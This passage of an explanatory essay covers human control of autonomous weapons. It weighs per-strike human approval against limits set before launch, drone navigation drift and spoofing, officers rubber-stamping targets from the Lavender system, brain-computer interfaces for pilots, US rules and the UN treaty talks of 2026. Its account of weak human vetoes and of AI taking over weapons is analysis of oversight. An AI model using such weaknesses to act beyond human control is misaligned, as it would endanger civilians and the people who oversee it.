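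The rule is sound, but it can remove much of the area the map was meant to open. Suppose drift grows by 2 per cent of the distance flown, so that a drone may be up to 400 metres off after 20 kilometres. It is then certain to be inside a square cell one kilometre wide only if its own navigation places it at least 400 metres from every edge. That leaves a square 200 metres wide, or 4 per cent of the cell. An error of 100 metres would leave 64 per cent, and an error of 500 metres would leave nothing. Drones that compare the ground with stored satellite images can correct some of this drift, though less easily at night or over featureless fields.

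False satellite signals are more dangerous than missing ones. If an enemy transmits signals that shift a drone's estimate of its position by a kilometre, the drone may attack at a farmhouse while its software places it over a riverbed. Testers would have to check whether the drone detects false signals, as well as how fast its position estimate drifts when signals are missing.

A target can also cross a boundary during an attack. A launcher that a drone selects in the riverbed could drive 280 metres during a 20-second attack and reach the farmyard before the drone hits it. The drone would need to keep checking until the last moment whether it is permitted to strike at the place of impact, and be able to break off safely.

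### The case for approving each strike

An officer who approves a particular strike can consider facts that aren't on any map. If the two men at the farmhouse raise a drilling mast, the officer can refuse the strike. A commander who classified the yard an hour earlier could only guess what would happen there.

Carey's evidence comes mainly from the most heavily jammed part of one war, and he accepts that careful approval still works where links are good. The Reaper above the farmhouse has a link, and its crew may have an hour to watch. The target planners for the war with Iran had days or weeks before the first missiles flew, so jamming cannot explain a failure to check a building that had stood beside a known base for years.

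When officers have too little attention to give each target, a force can often add officers. Spending half an hour on each of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day of that war would take 500 hours, or about 21 officers on duty around the clock. Collecting new pictures of each site would take many more people. Even so, a force that can fly and arm hundreds of aircraft can probably afford the reviewers, if it is willing to wait for them.

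Carey argues that a safeguard which works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. This is true if people rely on it where it doesn't work, as when a government calls a strike safe because somebody clicked "approve" on a frozen picture. But human approval that worked for only half of strikes would still protect the people near those targets. A force could require approval wherever there is a working link and enough time, and forbid attacks near civilians elsewhere.

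Under that policy, drones may not attack without a link, so some launchers will survive to fire at soldiers or towns. An enemy who learns the rule will also put launchers next to jammers. Supporters of approving each strike have to accept these losses or allow exceptions. Carey would create a system for exceptions, and his critics fear it would spread to places like the farmhouse, where nobody needs it.

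### A person who is present but does not look

Keating suggests that people who talk about keeping a human in the loop imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 Petrov was the officer on duty when a Soviet early-warning system detected an apparent American missile launch. He correctly judged it a false alarm and did not alert his superiors. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, an agreement that reflects the same faith in a person's final decision.

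Keating argues that this faith is often misplaced, because having a person involved does not ensure that anyone questions the machine. People handled the false report about the Chinese ship at every stage until aircraft were in the air. Keating also cites the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which reported that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

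This criticism partly supports Carey's case, because it shows that a signature may mean little. But it also applies to his map. An officer who accepts 200 software-drafted cells an hour may check them no more carefully than one who accepts 200 targets. Mistakenly approving a cell could also permit several wrong attacks instead of one. Moving the decision earlier gives people more time only if their superiors don't use that time to give them more decisions.

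Having Petrov there helped because he doubted what he saw and acted on his doubt. Like the farmhouse crew, other officers need the information and authority to do the same.

### Could people keep up by changing their brains?

A pilot with three to eight uncrewed wingmen may have only seconds for each decision. Engineers could slow the software down, but an enemy might then act first. Some military researchers have therefore considered making people faster with a brain-computer interface, a device on the scalp or implanted in the brain that turns neural signals into commands and can send data back. Air forces have altered the alertness of their crews before. Britain, for example, issued amphetamines to bomber and other aircrews during the Second World War.

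Enemark accepts that such a device might help a pilot stop a wrongful attack sooner. If a drone misidentified an airliner, for example, the pilot could cancel the missile with a thought instead of reaching for a screen. He still warns against the idea for two reasons.

A pilot with an implant might still be able to summon an armed drone after being captured. Soldiers are not allowed to attack prisoners, but in this case the captors might kill the pilot or remove the implant by force. Fear of hidden implants could also endanger captured pilots who don't have one.

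The device could also weaken the independence that makes a supervisor useful. If drone data arrived directly in the pilot's brain, the pilot might come to feel at one with the software, and overriding it might stop making sense. Enemark concludes that drones should be controllable without such enhancement.

Both dangers and the benefit are hypothetical. Designers might reduce the first danger with an implant that switches off when the pilot leaves the aircraft, but only if the enemy believed it was off. No experiment shows that pilots would merge their judgement with the software's, as Enemark fears. Other researchers he cites think brain interfaces could become the only way for people to keep pace with machines.

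The time saved may also be small. If a pilot needs ten seconds to judge a target and half a second to touch the screen, a device that removes the touch saves about 5 per cent. To save much more, it would have to speed up the judging too, and people are most likely to rely on the software when they judge quickly. Enemark mentions Britain's planned Tempest fighter, whose helmet sensors could let AI take over if the pilot became overwhelmed. That may save an unconscious pilot, but if it extended to weapons, people would lose control of them when the decisions were hardest.

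### American rules in December 2026

Directive 3000.09 allows a person to approve each strike, supervise with a veto or set limits before launch, provided that the level of human judgement is "appropriate". Tan (2026) argued in July in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions needed an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The 2023 version appears to remain in force. Weaver (2026) reported in June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump had ordered the military to adopt AI faster.

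That month the Senate Armed Services Committee added more detailed rules to its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to allow supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. In the same draft, the committee still endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

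These provisions come closest to supervision with a veto. It is unclear how a drone beyond radio contact could meet them, unless a self-deactivation timer counted as a way to end an attack. The draft would also ban AI outright from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have.

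The provision most relevant to Carey's certified ratings would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft was a committee's recommendation, and its language can change or disappear before a final bill becomes law.

The committee also wanted a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with responsibility for doctrine and training. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would take on similar work. Vincent reports that a Pentagon memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for its first operational capability. The command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not legislate.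 The memo describes the command's mission as building uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. This mission does not specify who must approve an attack, so much will depend on the doctrine the command's staff write.

Companies can also impose limits by refusing to supply software for certain uses. Google did this when it left Project Maven, but Palantir took its place. A developer's refusal therefore restricts only its own software. It can deprive a force of the best available model, but it gives an officer using another company's software no guidance on when to approve a strike.

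### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a new protocol. The protocol would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. In August, ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting these weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

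A purpose-built rocket launcher is military by nature, but an ordinary lorry that carries rockets becomes a lawful target only through its use. Under this proposal, a drone could therefore not attack the lorry without a human decision, even if everyone agreed that the lorry was helping to bombard the town. The restriction would mean that software did not have to make the harder kinds of identification, but it would also prevent drones from attacking some lawful targets on their own.

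The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), an expert group's December 2025 draft of possible rules, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under that draft, a drone that identifies, selects and engages a target by itself counts as autonomous even if a person set the parameters. Using such a drone would be illegal if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. States should also restrict targets, time, area and the number of attacks, and prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.

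These are mostly limits set before launch. The draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so it did not require a working veto. Carey's expiring permissions would be consistent with much of the draft, although an autonomous attack in a cell that contains a hospital might not be.

The group agreed on a final text on 4 September 2026, after late changes. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that the changes had removed important paragraphs, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's Dutch chair said the text still required human judgement and control. Russia told the same meeting that states should choose the form of control themselves. According to another UN transcript, Turkey said the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control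 of a weapon. Governments can therefore accept the same text while planning different forms of human control.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, while *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes it to Russia. The 128 members of the existing treaty under review decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

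Delegates instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. For now, the existing law of armed conflict applies to every attack, but no treaty specifically requires a person to approve each one. The American command is due to begin operating more than a year before the experts' mandate ends.
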